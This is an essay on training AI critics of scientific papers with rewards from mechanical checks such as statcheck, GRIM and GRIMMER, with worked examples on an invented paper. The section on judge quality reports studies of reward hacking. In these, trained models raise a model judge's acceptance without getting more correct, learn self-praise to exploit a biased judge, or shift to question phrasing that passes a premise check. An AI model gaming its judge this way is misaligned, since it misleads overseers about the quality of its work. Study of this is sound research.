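# Mechanically verifiable checks as reward sources for critics of research

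## What a research critic is and what it means to check a flaw mechanically

A research critic is an AI system that reads a scientific paper, along with any released code and data, and points out flaws. Most critics today are large language models. Journals and conferences have begun to try them because submissions have grown faster than the supply of qualified reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, ran such a system on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting.

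A critic outputs a list of claims, each naming a place in the paper and a fault there. Kim and colleagues collected such claims from three language models, at most five per paper, on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One claim concerns a method for simulating how molecules move. It points to the step where the program solves a matrix equation and quotes the line of source code that passes the matrix unchanged to a standard library routine. The objection is that this routine fails when the matrix is nearly singular, which can happen as the simulation adds molecular shapes that resemble one another. The claim also includes a small test in which the same code, run on a singular matrix, stops with an error. Other people can repeat that test, but they could not test a complaint that the evaluation "could be more thorough".

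### How reinforcement learning trains a critic

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several critiques of the same paper, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. An update to the model's weights then makes the higher-scoring critiques more likely.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to do mathematics. GRPO samples a group of outputs for one prompt and gives output *i* the advantage A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r), where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group's rewards. Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

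GRPO compares each critique only with the others in its group, which is why it often uses many more samples per prompt than older methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. The model learns nothing from a paper if all the critiques of it get the same score. If a false critique gets the highest score, the model learns to write more like it.

*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a small language model on 889 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with six sampled reviews per paper. The reward combines precision, the share of a critic's claims that are right, and recall, the share of the existing flaws that it finds. If a paper has ten flaws and a critic makes eight claims, four of which correctly identify different flaws, the critic's precision is 4/8 = 0.5 and its recall is 4/10 = 0.4.

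Critics can differ a lot in how they trade precision for recall. On the test papers of Ryu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 reached 73.8% recall and 29.3% precision, while their own 4-billion-parameter critic reached 51.4% recall and 47.4% precision. The experiment counted a claim as right only if it was both true and important. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real paper, so the recall figures measure coverage of the flaws that human reviewers and another language model had already raised.

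### Why the score is hard to get

Expert judgment is the obvious source of rewards, but it is slow. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, a little under ten minutes for each. Training needs far more ratings. Two passes over 889 papers, with six reviews per paper and seven or eight points per review, produce roughly 80,000 points. At the scientists' pace, rating them all would take on the order of 10,000 hours for a single training run.

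Experts also disagree, and they seem to disagree most about whether a criticism is significant, which is the judgment a critic most needs to learn. Ryu and colleagues had three PhD students label the same 226 review points as high-quality or not, and the average correlation between two students' labels was 0.597. In a larger study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8% of cases, but on how significant it was, on a three-level scale, in only 59.9%. The 85.8% somewhat overstates agreement because most criticisms were correct, so two people who nearly always answered "correct" would often agree by chance. The estimated agreement beyond chance is 0.28 to 0.82 for correctness, depending on the statistic, and 0.31 or 0.44 for significance.

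A language model can replace the experts as a judge. It is fast, but it makes errors that a model can learn to exploit during training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with a fixed model judge as the only source of reward. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key. In one pairing of model and judge, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.69 to 0.90 over 150 training steps, while the share of correct answers went from 0.61 to 0.59. The same model and recipe gained about five percentage points in accuracy with correct labels as the reward, so the judge was probably the reason accuracy didn't improve. The evidence is weaker for an even smaller model, whose accuracy was also flat but which had no detectable gain from correct labels either. One of the accepted answers is correct until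 the last step, where it adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

The same pattern appears when researchers deliberately give the judge a weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias, for instance a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight settings, the biased score kept climbing while the score without the bias stalled or fell. On a benchmark of health questions, the model that had learned self-praise fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bias produced a score of 47.4. These experiments show how training responds to a bias the judge already has, but they reveal little about how many such biases ordinary judges have.

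*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) offers evidence on the other side, arguing that language model training is robust to erroneous rewards, but it does not try to establish which errors cause which training outcomes. It seems quite possible that scattered errors do little harm while errors a model can produce at will do a lot.

The quality of the judge matters a great deal for critics. Part of the reward in *PaperCritic* comes from a small model that decides whether a criticism rests on true premises. When Ryu and colleagues replaced only that model with a weaker version, the critic's precision fell from 47.4% to 20.4%. They also found that the share of the critic's points containing the words "can you" rose from zero to 71.9% after reinforcement learning, and that points with the phrase passed the test of true premises more often. This may be only because a question asserts less than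 an accusation, leaving the judge less to reject, but a request for missing evidence can also be the more careful criticism. Ryu and colleagues leave the cause open.

Another option is to reward something that a program can compare. *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian et al., 2025) describes reviewing as "a non-verifiable problem with a partially verifiable outcome", where the outcome is the reviewer's numerical rating of the paper. A program compares the model's rating with the average human rating. Training that rewarded only this match and correct formatting produced generic reviews, which a model judge rated about the same as those from before reinforcement learning. I would expect this, because a review can give an accurate rating without saying anything true about what is wrong with the paper.

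### Mechanical checks and verifiable rewards

A program can catch some faults without a judge. For example, *PaperCritic* once claimed that an equation in a paper was wrong, but its proposed correction matched the original symbol for symbol. A program that compares two strings would have rejected the claim.

A mechanical check is a procedure that a program can run to a definite result without a person or model judging the merits. A verifiable reward is a training reward computed from the result of such a check. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) uses this kind of reward to train models to answer biomedical questions by searching paper abstracts. When asked which gene is mutated in childhood retinoblastoma, the model earns 1 for "RB1" or a listed synonym and 0 for anything else. Programmers' unit tests, which run a piece of code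 and compare its output with the expected output, can supply rewards in the same way.

*PaperSearchQA* leaves out yes-or-no questions because a model that guesses will be right about half the time, and training will then reinforce whatever faulty reasoning came before the guess. A critic that only had to say whether a paper contains an error would have the same problem. A critic that has to identify the error and where it occurs is much less likely to be right by luck, and its claim can be used to work out what a program should check. For example, if the critic claims that a p-value does not follow from the numbers printed beside it, a program can recalculate the p-value from those numbers and compare it with the printed one.

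A check can give a definite result and still be wrong. Its accuracy on the kind of flaw it looks for can be described by two rates. Sensitivity is the share of flawed cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it passes. The same rates can describe a model's verdicts. Kim and colleagues used a language model to decide whether two criticisms made the same point, and on 164 pairs that people had labelled, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%.

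When flaws are rare, a large share of a check's alarms can be false even with rates like these. If 50 of 1,000 reported results were wrong, a check with the same two rates would flag about 44 of them and about 30 of the 950 sound results, so roughly four in ten of its alarms would be false.

### An invented paper

An invented example shows what checks can do. A paper compares two groups of 28 people each, who give whole-number ratings. It reports a mean of 5.19 for one group and "t(54) = 1.80, p = .039" for the comparison between the groups. The authors conclude from this that the groups differ. Their analysis code excludes some participants under a rule that the text does not mention. One experimenter tested the first group and another tested the second.

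The 1.80 is a test statistic, a number that measures how strongly the data count against the assumption of no difference. For a t-test, it is the difference between the two group means divided by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance. The 54 is the degrees of freedom, which determine the shape of the distribution one compares the statistic to. In the standard two-group test, it is the number of people minus two. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no difference. Many fields call a result statistically significant when p is below .05.

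### Mismatch, error and consequence

If a program checks this paper and reports that two things disagree, three questions arise, and the check may answer only some of them.

Programs are good at checking whether a mismatch exists. They can recalculate a number or compare a rule in the code with its description in the text, and if they have read their inputs correctly, the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper. Any mismatch that a check reports is a discrepancy, whatever its cause.

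A mismatch may not be an error. Authors round numbers, use less common versions of a test and describe procedures in a supplement that the program never opened. A discrepancy with a legitimate explanation of this sort is a benign discrepancy. In the invented paper, the exclusion rule is missing from the text, but a reader would still want to know whether the rule removed anyone and whether the authors disclosed it elsewhere. A flaw is checkable if a check can confirm from the available materials that the flaw is real.

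A flaw is consequential if correcting it would change or seriously weaken a main conclusion of the paper. A program can sometimes help by repeating the analysis with the correction, but someone has to decide which conclusions are the main ones and how much they depend on the corrected number.

For the claim about the molecular simulation, running the code on a singular matrix shows that the routine can fail, but not that the matrix came close to singular in any reported simulation, let alone that a published result would change.

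Correct criticisms are often minor. In the dataset of Ryu and colleagues, a language model judged that 55% of 23,000 review points rested on correct premises. Of those, 94.6% had a clear link to a main claim of the paper or its evidence, but only 49.2% raised a concern of at least moderate severity. The model agreed with experts only moderately, about as much as the experts agreed with each other, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, rewarding every correct criticism equally would mean rewarding many minor ones. In Kim and colleagues' rating form, the scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct, and rated its significance only if it was.

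### What a check needs

Checks also differ in the materials they require, and some need only the paper's text. The tool statcheck recomputes a p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom printed beside it. The GRIM test checks whether a mean is arithmetically possible for a given number of whole-number ratings. Both could run on the invented paper because it contains all the numbers they need.

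Other checks also need the code and the data, so that a program can rerun the analysis and compare its output with the published figures. Code without data still allows some comparisons, and the exclusion rule in the invented paper can be found only by reading the code.

The most demanding checks need full run records, which are logs of the settings and results of every run of an experiment, including unreported runs. With these, a program can trace a published number to the run that produced it, or detect that the authors ran an experiment ten times and reported one. Code and data alone may show that a result can be obtained without showing how the authors obtained it.

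The materials a critic can see therefore limit which of its claims anyone can check using those same materials. The critic of Ryu and colleagues reads only a paper's title, abstract and section text. The reviewing agents of Kim and colleagues could open supplementary files and submitted code and run commands. Of the 82 papers in that study, 74% came with source code, with a median of 18 files and 8,285 in one case. The share could well be lower elsewhere, because the sample consists of papers with public peer reviews and a public earlier version of the manuscript, mostly from a single journal. Submitted code may also come without the data or the run records.

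## Recomputing p-values from reported test statistics

Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten wrote statcheck, a free package for the statistical language R. It can check a printed p-value without the data, because the test statistic and the degrees of freedom together determine what the p-value should be.

### How statcheck works

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe four steps. The program first converts a PDF or HTML file to plain text. It then searches the text for results in American Psychological Association (APA) format, such as "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001". The search uses regular expressions, which are patterns of characters that text either matches or doesn't, so no model has to interpret the sentence. The patterns cover t, F, χ² and Z tests and correlations, and later versions add a test common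 in meta-analyses.

The third step is to recompute the p-value. For a t-test, p = 2 × P(T ≥ |t|), where T follows the t distribution with the printed degrees of freedom. The factor of 2 makes the test two-tailed, so it counts extreme differences in either direction. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction, so its p-value is half as large if the result goes that way. By default, statcheck treats every test as two-tailed.

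In the last step, the program compares the two p-values and flags an inconsistency only if rounding cannot explain the mismatch. Nuijten and colleagues give the example "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, which contradicts the reported p < .05. But a printed 2.0 can stand for anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498. Since some of these are below .05, the result passes. Authors also round p-values, so a printed .039 can stand for anything from .0385 to .0395.

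An inconsistency is gross if it changes whether the result is significant at .05. The current version of the program labels this a "decision inconsistency". A printed "p = .05" counts as significant, because authors treated it that way in 94.3% of the 236 cases that Nuijten and colleagues inspected. A printed "p = .000" counts as an inconsistency, because a p-value cannot be exactly zero.

### The check on the invented paper

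The invented paper reports "t(54) = 1.80, p = .039", but the two-tailed p-value is about .077. Rounding makes little difference, since t-values from 1.795 to 1.805 give p-values from about .077 to .078. Statcheck flags a gross inconsistency because the printed value is below .05 and the recomputed one is above it.

The three printed numbers cannot all belong to an ordinary two-tailed test, but the check doesn't show which of them is wrong, or whether any of them is. A t of about 2.12 would give a two-tailed p of .039, so the authors may have mistyped the statistic. Or they may have run a one-tailed test, because .039 is half of .077 after rounding. Nuijten and colleagues make the same point with a slipped decimal point. "F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001" is a gross inconsistency, but if the true statistic is 12.03, the p-value was right all along. The program can therefore confirm a critic's claim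 that the numbers do not fit together, but it can't confirm that the p-value is wrong, still less that the groups do not differ.

Statcheck has an option for one-tailed tests, which is off by default on its website. When the option is on, the program searches the whole article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If it finds one of these words, and an inconsistent result would be correct as a one-tailed test, it passes the result, even if the word comes from a sentence about a different analysis. The program can therefore give opposite verdicts on the invented paper depending on a setting and on one word elsewhere in the text, and anyone who uses it as a source of rewards has to decide which verdict to count.

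### How common the inconsistencies are

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. It extracted 258,105 p-values from 16,695 of them. Of these 16,695 articles, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistency and 12.9% contained at least one gross inconsistency.

The rates per p-value are much lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%. The median article contains 11 p-values, so even a low error rate per result puts an error in a large share of papers. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 57.6% of articles had an inconsistency, the highest share of the eight journals, because its articles reported about 23 results each. Its rate per p-value was among the lowest. The study found no general increase in inconsistencies over the years, and if anything a slight decline.

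Gross errors were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Because authors report most of their results as significant, these rates imply that roughly six in seven gross errors made a nonsignificant result look significant. Some authors may round p-values down on purpose, and others may be slower to double-check a result they hoped for. Journals may also be more likely to publish papers in which an error made a result look significant. The study cannot separate these explanations. Statcheck also cannot distinguish a test of a paper's main hypothesis from a routine test of whether the experimental treatment worked as intended, so 12.9% is not the share of papers with a wrong conclusion.

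The figures are similar in linguistics. Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, ran statcheck on 13,065 articles published in 13 journals between 2000 and 2023. The program could read results in 48% of the articles, and of those, 49% had an inconsistency and 12% had a gross one. In 68% of the gross cases, the reported p-value was significant and the recomputed one was not.

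Etemady and Roettger also examined whether gross errors matter. They read the sentence around the flagged result in 164 articles with a gross inconsistency. In 155 cases they could tell how the articles' authors had interpreted the result, and in 132 of these (85%) the interpretation followed the printed p-value. In the other 23 the interpretation fit the recomputed value, so the printed p-value was probably a typing error. This makes it less likely that most gross errors are typing errors in the p-value, but 85% is not the rate of false conclusions, because the interpretation would also match the printed p-value if that value was correct and the test statistic was mistyped.

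### What happened when journals adopted it

Two psychology journals, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, made statcheck part of peer review. In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, Nuijten and Wicherts (2024) compared them with two similar journals that had not. Their preregistered analysis covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 extracted statistics from before and after the change. Both ordinary and gross inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that adopted statcheck, which Nuijten and Wicherts call "preliminary support" for its usefulness.

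The control journals make it unlikely that a field-wide trend explains the difference. But journals were not randomly assigned to use statcheck, and editors who introduce it may well make other reforms around the same time. With only two adopting journals, it is hard to separate the effect of statcheck from the effects of any other reforms.

How authors respond to a flag also matters. They can check their output and correct the wrong number, which is what the journals want. They can also change the p-value to fit a mistyped test statistic, which makes the numbers agree but the paper worse. Or they can rewrite the result in a form the program does not recognise, which removes it from the count. The overall decline does not show how often each happened. I would guess that most authors made honest corrections, since these take little effort.

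### What the program misses

Because statcheck finds results with a regular expression, it misses any that are formatted in ways the expression doesn't cover. It misses a result if another number, such as an effect size, comes between the test statistic and the p-value, as in "F(2, 70) = 4.48, MSE = 6.61, p < .02". It also misses results that use square brackets instead of parentheses, or a semicolon instead of a comma. Tables are a larger problem, because they rarely give the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value side by side. The degrees of freedom may be in the caption, and the p-value may appear only as an asterisk.

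Nuijten and colleagues tested statcheck on 49 psychology articles from which other researchers had extracted 1,148 results by hand. The program found 67.5% of them. Most of the missed results had something between the statistic and the p-value (201 results) or were in tables (150). Later counts on nearly the same set are lower, at 61.2% for one version of the program and 57.9% according to *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results*. According to the statcheck website, the program finds about 60% of results in typical psychology journals and correctly classifies between 96.2% and 99.9% of those it extracts, although critics object that it flags legitimate p-values corrected for multiple testing.

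The 60% applies to a field in which most journals require APA style. Nuijten and colleagues kept to psychology because they found few journals in other social sciences that used it. Even within psychology, coverage varies by journal. Statcheck found readable results in 85.1% of articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* but in only 24.1% of the psychology articles from the publisher PLOS, though the difference may partly reflect how often authors run significance tests. Nuijten and Polanin (2020) applied statcheck to 402 meta-analyses from the social sciences, and only 87 had APA-style results in their text. Linguistics is a partial exception. Etemady and Roettger included five journals that do not explicitly encourage APA style, and statcheck could read about the same share of articles there as in the others. Statcheck cannot check a machine-learning paper that reports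 accuracies in a table and no significance tests.

Better patterns can recover some of the tables. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (Böschen, 2026) describes a package that turns each table into text, replaces asterisks with the p-values given in the footnote, and recomputes what it can. It works best on articles in a structured web format. It often fails on PDF files because they store a table as little more than characters positioned on a page.

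Filling in missing information also creates new errors. If a table gives no degrees of freedom, the package can take the sample size from the caption and subtract two. That is correct for a comparison of two groups but too high for a regression with several variables. Suppose a regression on 20 people estimates six parameters and reports t = 2.12 with p = .052. The true degrees of freedom are 14, and the reported p-value is correct. With the guessed value of 18, the recomputed p-value is .048, and the package wrongly reports a gross inconsistency. Böschen warns about this bias and notes that it disappears as samples grow.

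### Extraction with language models

A language model can read results in any format and pass the numbers to an ordinary program. Pleunes (2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in a Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*. A script cuts each article into overlapping segments of 500 words. For every test in a segment, the model fills in a form with the type of test, the degrees of freedom, the statistic, the p-value with its "=", "<" or ">" sign, and whether the test was one-tailed. Conventional code then recalculates the p-value. Pleunes ran each article three times and kept the most frequent output, which cost about two cents per article.

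The script found 805 of 869 hand-coded results, or 92.6%. The share rises to 98.4% after excluding 51 results that did not meet the dataset's criteria, most of which had no p-value to check. Neither figure can be compared directly with statcheck's 61.2%, because Pleunes left out eight articles whose web versions lacked the tables containing their results. A more cautious comparison counts every result in those articles as missed, so the script finds 805 of the 1,120 results in the full set, about 72%, against 685 for statcheck. The script still finds more results than statcheck on this count, but it has not been tested on tables.

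The model's mistakes also caused false alarms, which matter for training. A regular expression that fails usually finds nothing, so a real flaw goes unrewarded. With a model, the calculation is still mechanical, but its inputs depend on the model's reading of the paper, and a misread number or sign can make the program report a flaw that does not exist. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, 4 of the script's 64 alarms were false. The model had miscopied the sign before the p-value in three of them and mistaken a one-tailed test for a two-tailed one in the fourth.

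One safeguard is to require that every extracted number appear in the paper. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a system for automated meta-analysis, has a second model check this and mark a result as hallucinated if its core numbers are nowhere in the text. A plain text search could do much of this checking, but it would not catch real numbers that are wrongly combined. For example, statcheck cannot read "F(1, 15) = 19.9 and 5.16, p < .001 and p < .05, respectively". If a model reads it instead and pairs 5.16 with "p < .001", both numbers pass the search, but the recalculated p-value is about .04, which raises a false alarm. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, similarly objects that checks that only confirm a value is present miss real numbers attached to the wrong claim.

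Language models can also do the comparison itself. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) uses them to look for sample sizes that change between sections without explanation, numbers in the text that contradict a table, and statistical results that contradict their description in words. This covers far more than p-values, but the check then has the weaknesses of any model judge. Once the numbers are extracted, a program could still do some of these comparisons, such as checking whether percentages add up to 100.

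How well extraction works depends heavily on where the numbers appear in a paper. A test statistic, its degrees of freedom and its p-value usually appear together. The GRIM test needs a mean, its sample size and evidence that the responses were whole numbers, which may be pages apart. Pleunes tried to automate GRIM with the larger GPT-4o on 40 articles that the test's creators, Nicholas Brown and James Heathers, had already examined. The script flagged 117 means as impossible, while Brown and Heathers had marked 61. Only 20 were on both lists, which gives a precision of 17% and a recall of 33% if their marks are treated as correct. They had probably missed some, so the true precision may be a little higher. But the script also raised 13 false alarms in ten articles that contained no means suitable for the test.

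Most of the false alarms came from running the test on means of non-integer data, to which it does not apply. Over half of the missed cases were in tables. GPT-4o is now old, and a current model that can read the whole paper at once would probably do much better. But the program would still depend on the model to decide whether the test applies.

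## Testing whether a reported mean or standard deviation is possible

The GRIM (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means) test uses only division to check whether a reported mean is possible. When 28 people each give a whole-number rating, the ratings add up to a whole number, and their mean is that total divided by 28. Possible means are therefore 1/28 apart, and this step size is called the granularity. Most two-decimal numbers are not the rounded result of any such division. If a paper reports one of them as the mean, then the mean, the number of people or the description of the ratings must be wrong.

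### How GRIM works

The mean of N whole numbers is k/N for some whole number k. A mean reported to D decimals is therefore possible only if k/N rounds to it for some k. A program checks this by multiplying the reported mean by N and trying the whole numbers on either side of the result.

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduces the method with a made-up study of whether a soft drink makes people believe that pigs can fly. The study reports a mean of 5.19 for 28 people, each of whom gave a whole-number rating. Since 5.19 × 28 = 145.32, the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so the reported mean is impossible. The calculation is the same whether the ratings run from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7.

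A program that checks means must allow for different rounding rules. The mean of eight ratings that add up to 13 is exactly 1.625, which most people round to 1.63 but some software rounds to 1.62. Brown and Heathers accept both. The program must also keep trailing zeros. For 28 people, a mean of "5.20" is impossible, but "5.2" is possible because it could stand for 5.21. A program that stores the printed mean as a number drops the zero and so misses the error. For this reason, scrutiny's *GRIM*, the guide to an R package that runs these tests, tells users to enter means as text.

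### How many wrong means it catches

A mean reported to two decimals can end in 100 ways, from .00 to .99. For 28 people, the fractional part of the true mean is one of 0/28, 1/28 and so on up to 27/28. These values are more than 0.01 apart, so each rounds to a different ending. The other 72 endings are impossible. If someone replaces the correct mean with a random number, GRIM therefore has a 72% chance of catching it.

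The same argument works for any N below 10^D and gives a power of 1 − N/10^D, where power is the share of random wrong means that the test catches. With two decimals, the power is 90% for 10 people and 50% for 50 people. It is zero for 100 or more people, because every ending is possible. The formula overstates the power for some sample sizes if the program accepts a final 5 rounded either up or down. The loss is largest for 40 and 80 people, because in both cases 20 of the possible fractions, such as .025 and .075, can round either way. The power drops from 60% to 40% for 40 people and from 20% to zero for 80.

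The test is more likely to flag a paper with several mistyped means than a paper with one. Brown and Heathers give the example of a paper with six mistyped means, each calculated from 75 people. Each mean has a 75% chance of looking possible, but the chance that all six do is 0.75^6, or about 18%.

Many wrong means are not random numbers, though. If the authors average the wrong column, the result is still a whole number divided by N, so it passes GRIM. Means calculated correctly from fabricated ratings also pass. GRIM is good at finding numbers that did not come from the stated number of whole-number responses, but a pass is only weak evidence that the analysis was right.

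### Scales with several items

Psychologists often ask several questions about the same thing and average the answers. If N people each answer L questions, the overall mean is the sum of N × L whole numbers divided by N × L, so N × L replaces N in both the test and the power formula. For example, if 21 people answer three questions and the reported mean is 3.77, N × L is 63, and 3.77 × 63 = 237.51. The nearest possible means are 237/63, which rounds to 3.76, and 238/63, which rounds to 3.78, so the reported mean is impossible. With 25 people and five questions, N × L is 125, and the test can't rule out any mean reported to two decimals.

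A check that ignores the number of questions in a scale can flag possible means as impossible. In an example from scrutiny, 40 people answer a three-question scale, and a program that assumes a single question flags three of six hypothetical means, although all six are possible. The invented paper's mean of 5.19 would also pass if each rating were the average of three answers, since 436/84 rounds to 5.19.

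### Percentages

GRIM works on larger samples when a paper reports percentages. A percentage given to one decimal place is a proportion given to three, so the test has some power up to 1,000 people. In an example from Brown and Heathers, 29.1% of 847 people is impossible because 246 people would be reported as 29.0% and 247 as 29.2%.

This makes the test relevant to machine learning, where statcheck usually finds no results it can check. A model's accuracy on a set of 500 test questions moves in steps of 0.2 percentage points, so a single run can't score 71.3%. If the figure is an average of five runs, the steps shrink to 0.04 points, and the test can't rule out any score reported to one decimal. A program would therefore need the number of runs before calling the figure impossible.

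### The original study

Brown and Heathers searched three leading psychology journals for recent articles containing the word "Likert", the name of a common type of rating scale. They examined 260 articles and could test 71. Most of the others had no suitable data or had samples too large for the test, even though the search term favoured articles with ratings. Thirty-six of the 71 (50.7%) contained at least one inconsistent mean or percentage. Brown and Heathers judged the problems minor in 15 articles, moderate in 5 and substantial in 16. These 36 are about 14% of all the articles examined, but nobody knows how many errors the untestable articles contained.

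Brown and Heathers then requested the data for the 21 articles with moderate or substantial problems. They received data for eight, and a ninth author checked the suspicious numbers and reported back. All nine articles contained reporting errors, and eight contained errors that GRIM can detect. This is strong evidence that a GRIM failure usually reflects a real reporting error, although nine cases are few and they had selected the articles that looked worst.

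The causes varied. In one article, a spreadsheet formula selected the wrong cells, so it averaged one condition's mean and standard deviation with the other condition's data, as if they were two more participants. In another, Brown and Heathers found so many further errors that they thought there was a strong case for retraction. But in five of the nine, a wrong sample size, which is often a harmless slip, explained most or all of the impossible means. The invented paper could have the same problem, since its code excludes participants and 5.19 is a possible mean for 27 people (140/27 = 5.185).

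Brown and Heathers, who invented the test, also misread one of the nine articles. They mistook an average of several questions for a single question and flagged means that were correct. Reading the method section correctly is evidently the hard part of the test.

Sometimes a paper does not give the necessary sample size. One published study, described in scrutiny, reported means of 5.3 and 4.71 for two groups with 40 people in total. If each group had 20 people, 4.71 would be impossible. With 17 people in that group and 23 in the other, both means are possible, and at least two other splits also allow both. A critic that called the mean impossible would be assuming equal groups, which the paper does not state.

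A second check can help locate an error. In another example from Brown and Heathers, two groups of 44 people have means of 5.36 and 4.77, and a t-test gives t = 2.31. If the authors mistype the first mean as 5.63, GRIM flags it. A program can then recalculate t from the printed means and standard deviations, which gives 3.36. Because the printed t is still 2.31, the most likely explanation is a typing error in the mean that didn't affect the analysis.

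### GRIMMER and standard deviations

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely values spread around their mean. For whole-number data, it too can take only certain values. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, found this by using a computer to list the possible samples of each size and looking for patterns in their variances (the squares of their SDs). For five whole numbers, the smallest possible variances, calculated here as the average squared distance from the mean, are 0, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.4. A variance of 0.16 is possible only if the mean ends in .2 or .8. GRIMMER uses these patterns to test whether a mean and an SD can belong to the same sample.

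In a 2018 blog post, Allard replaced the lists with algebra. For n whole numbers with mean m and sample standard deviation s, the definition of s can be rearranged to

sum of squares = (n − 1) × s² + n × m²

The left side is a sum of squared whole numbers, so it must be a whole number. It must also have the same parity as the sum of the original numbers, because squaring a whole number never changes whether it is even or odd.

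Allard's example comes from a published study in which 18 people rated how guilty they felt about the amount they had eaten. The reported mean is 3.44 and the SD is 2.47.

1. The mean passes GRIM, because 62/18 rounds to 3.44. The ratings therefore add up to 62, which is even.
2. The exact mean is 62/18, so n × m² = 62²/18 = 213.56.
3. A printed SD of 2.47 can stand for anything from 2.465 to 2.475, so (n − 1) × s² lies between 103.30 and 104.14.
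4. The sum of squares therefore lies between 316.85 and 317.69. The only whole number in that range is 317, which is odd.

No 18 whole-number ratings can have both this mean and this SD, although each looks unremarkable alone.

The algebra also shows when the test stops working. When the SD is reported to two decimals, rounding leaves a range for the sum of squares that is about 0.02 × s × (n − 1) wide, and the candidates of the right parity (even or odd) are 2 apart. The test therefore catches roughly 1 − s × (n − 1)/100 of random wrong SDs, which is 58% in the example and none once s × (n − 1) reaches 100. This fits Anaya's simulations, where the test had no power for SDs above 2 at sample sizes of 51 or more. For SDs below 1, GRIMMER still caught 56% at a sample size of 99, where GRIM catches only 1%.

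Allard ran the new version on about 11 million combinations of mean, SD and sample size, with samples of 5 to 50. GRIM ruled out 76% of them, and the SD test ruled out another 12%, about half of what GRIM had let through. The program raised no false alarms on 100,000 simulated samples of whole numbers. This tests the arithmetic well, but the simulation always gave the program the correct sample size and type of data.

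The documentation of scrutiny notes that its version of GRIMMER and Allard's disagree in a small number of cases, usually because Allard's flags an inconsistency and scrutiny's does not. Computers store most decimals only approximately, so scrutiny allows a tiny tolerance when comparing two SDs to avoid treating equal values as different. Anyone who uses GRIMMER for rewards would do well to discard the cases where the two versions disagree.

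### DEBIT and SPRITE

DEBIT, the descriptive binary test, covers data that consist only of zeros and ones, such as whether each participant is married. The mean m of such data is the share of ones, and together with the sample size n it fixes the SD at √(m(1 − m) × n/(n − 1)). An example in scrutiny's *DEBIT* has a mean of 0.19, an SD of 0.35 and a sample of 1,683. The SD should be about 0.39, and rounding can't explain the difference. DEBIT works on samples far too large for GRIM, but few papers report the SD of a yes-or-no variable, which the test requires.

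SPRITE (Sample Parameter Reconstruction via Iterative Techniques) tries to rebuild the data. It starts from a set of whole numbers with the reported sample size and mean, then shifts values up and down in pairs, keeping the mean fixed, until the SD also matches. Unlike GRIMMER, it accounts for the scale's lowest and highest possible answers. In an extreme example from Anaya, a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 100.8 for five whole numbers pass GRIMMER, although no five non-negative whole numbers can produce them.

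If SPRITE finds a matching sample, the reported figures are possible, but it can miss samples, so finding none doesn't prove the figures impossible. CLOSURE, an exhaustive method available in the R package unsum (*Reconstruct Raw Data from Summary Statistics*), lists every sample that fits, so an empty list proves that the figures are impossible under the stated limits. The unsum documentation recommends SPRITE when CLOSURE takes too long.

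Reconstructed data can also look strange without being impossible. Suppose 20 people answer on a scale from 1 to 7, with a mean of 4.00 and an SD of 3.08. The only sample that fits has ten ones and ten sevens. That split may seem implausible, but a controversial question could produce it.

### Impossible and improbable results

Some well-known methods for finding suspicious papers detect only improbable results. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, developed one for randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. Papers on these trials usually begin with a baseline table comparing the groups' characteristics before treatment, such as age and weight. Because chance formed the groups, the differences between them should be of the size that chance produces. Carlisle's method calculates a p-value for each row of the table and combines these into a single p-value for the trial. An extreme value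 means that the groups are more different or more alike than chance would normally make them.

Honest trials sometimes produce extreme results too, so a program that flags the most extreme 0.1% at each end will flag about ten of every 5,000 trials that had no problem. Whether a flagged trial is likely to be flawed depends on how common flawed trials are, which nobody knows exactly. The calculation also treats the rows as independent, but taller people tend to be heavier, so a chance difference in height often comes with a difference in weight. A program can compute the probability, but someone has to choose the threshold for an accusation, and no threshold separates flawed trials from honest ones that got extreme results by chance.

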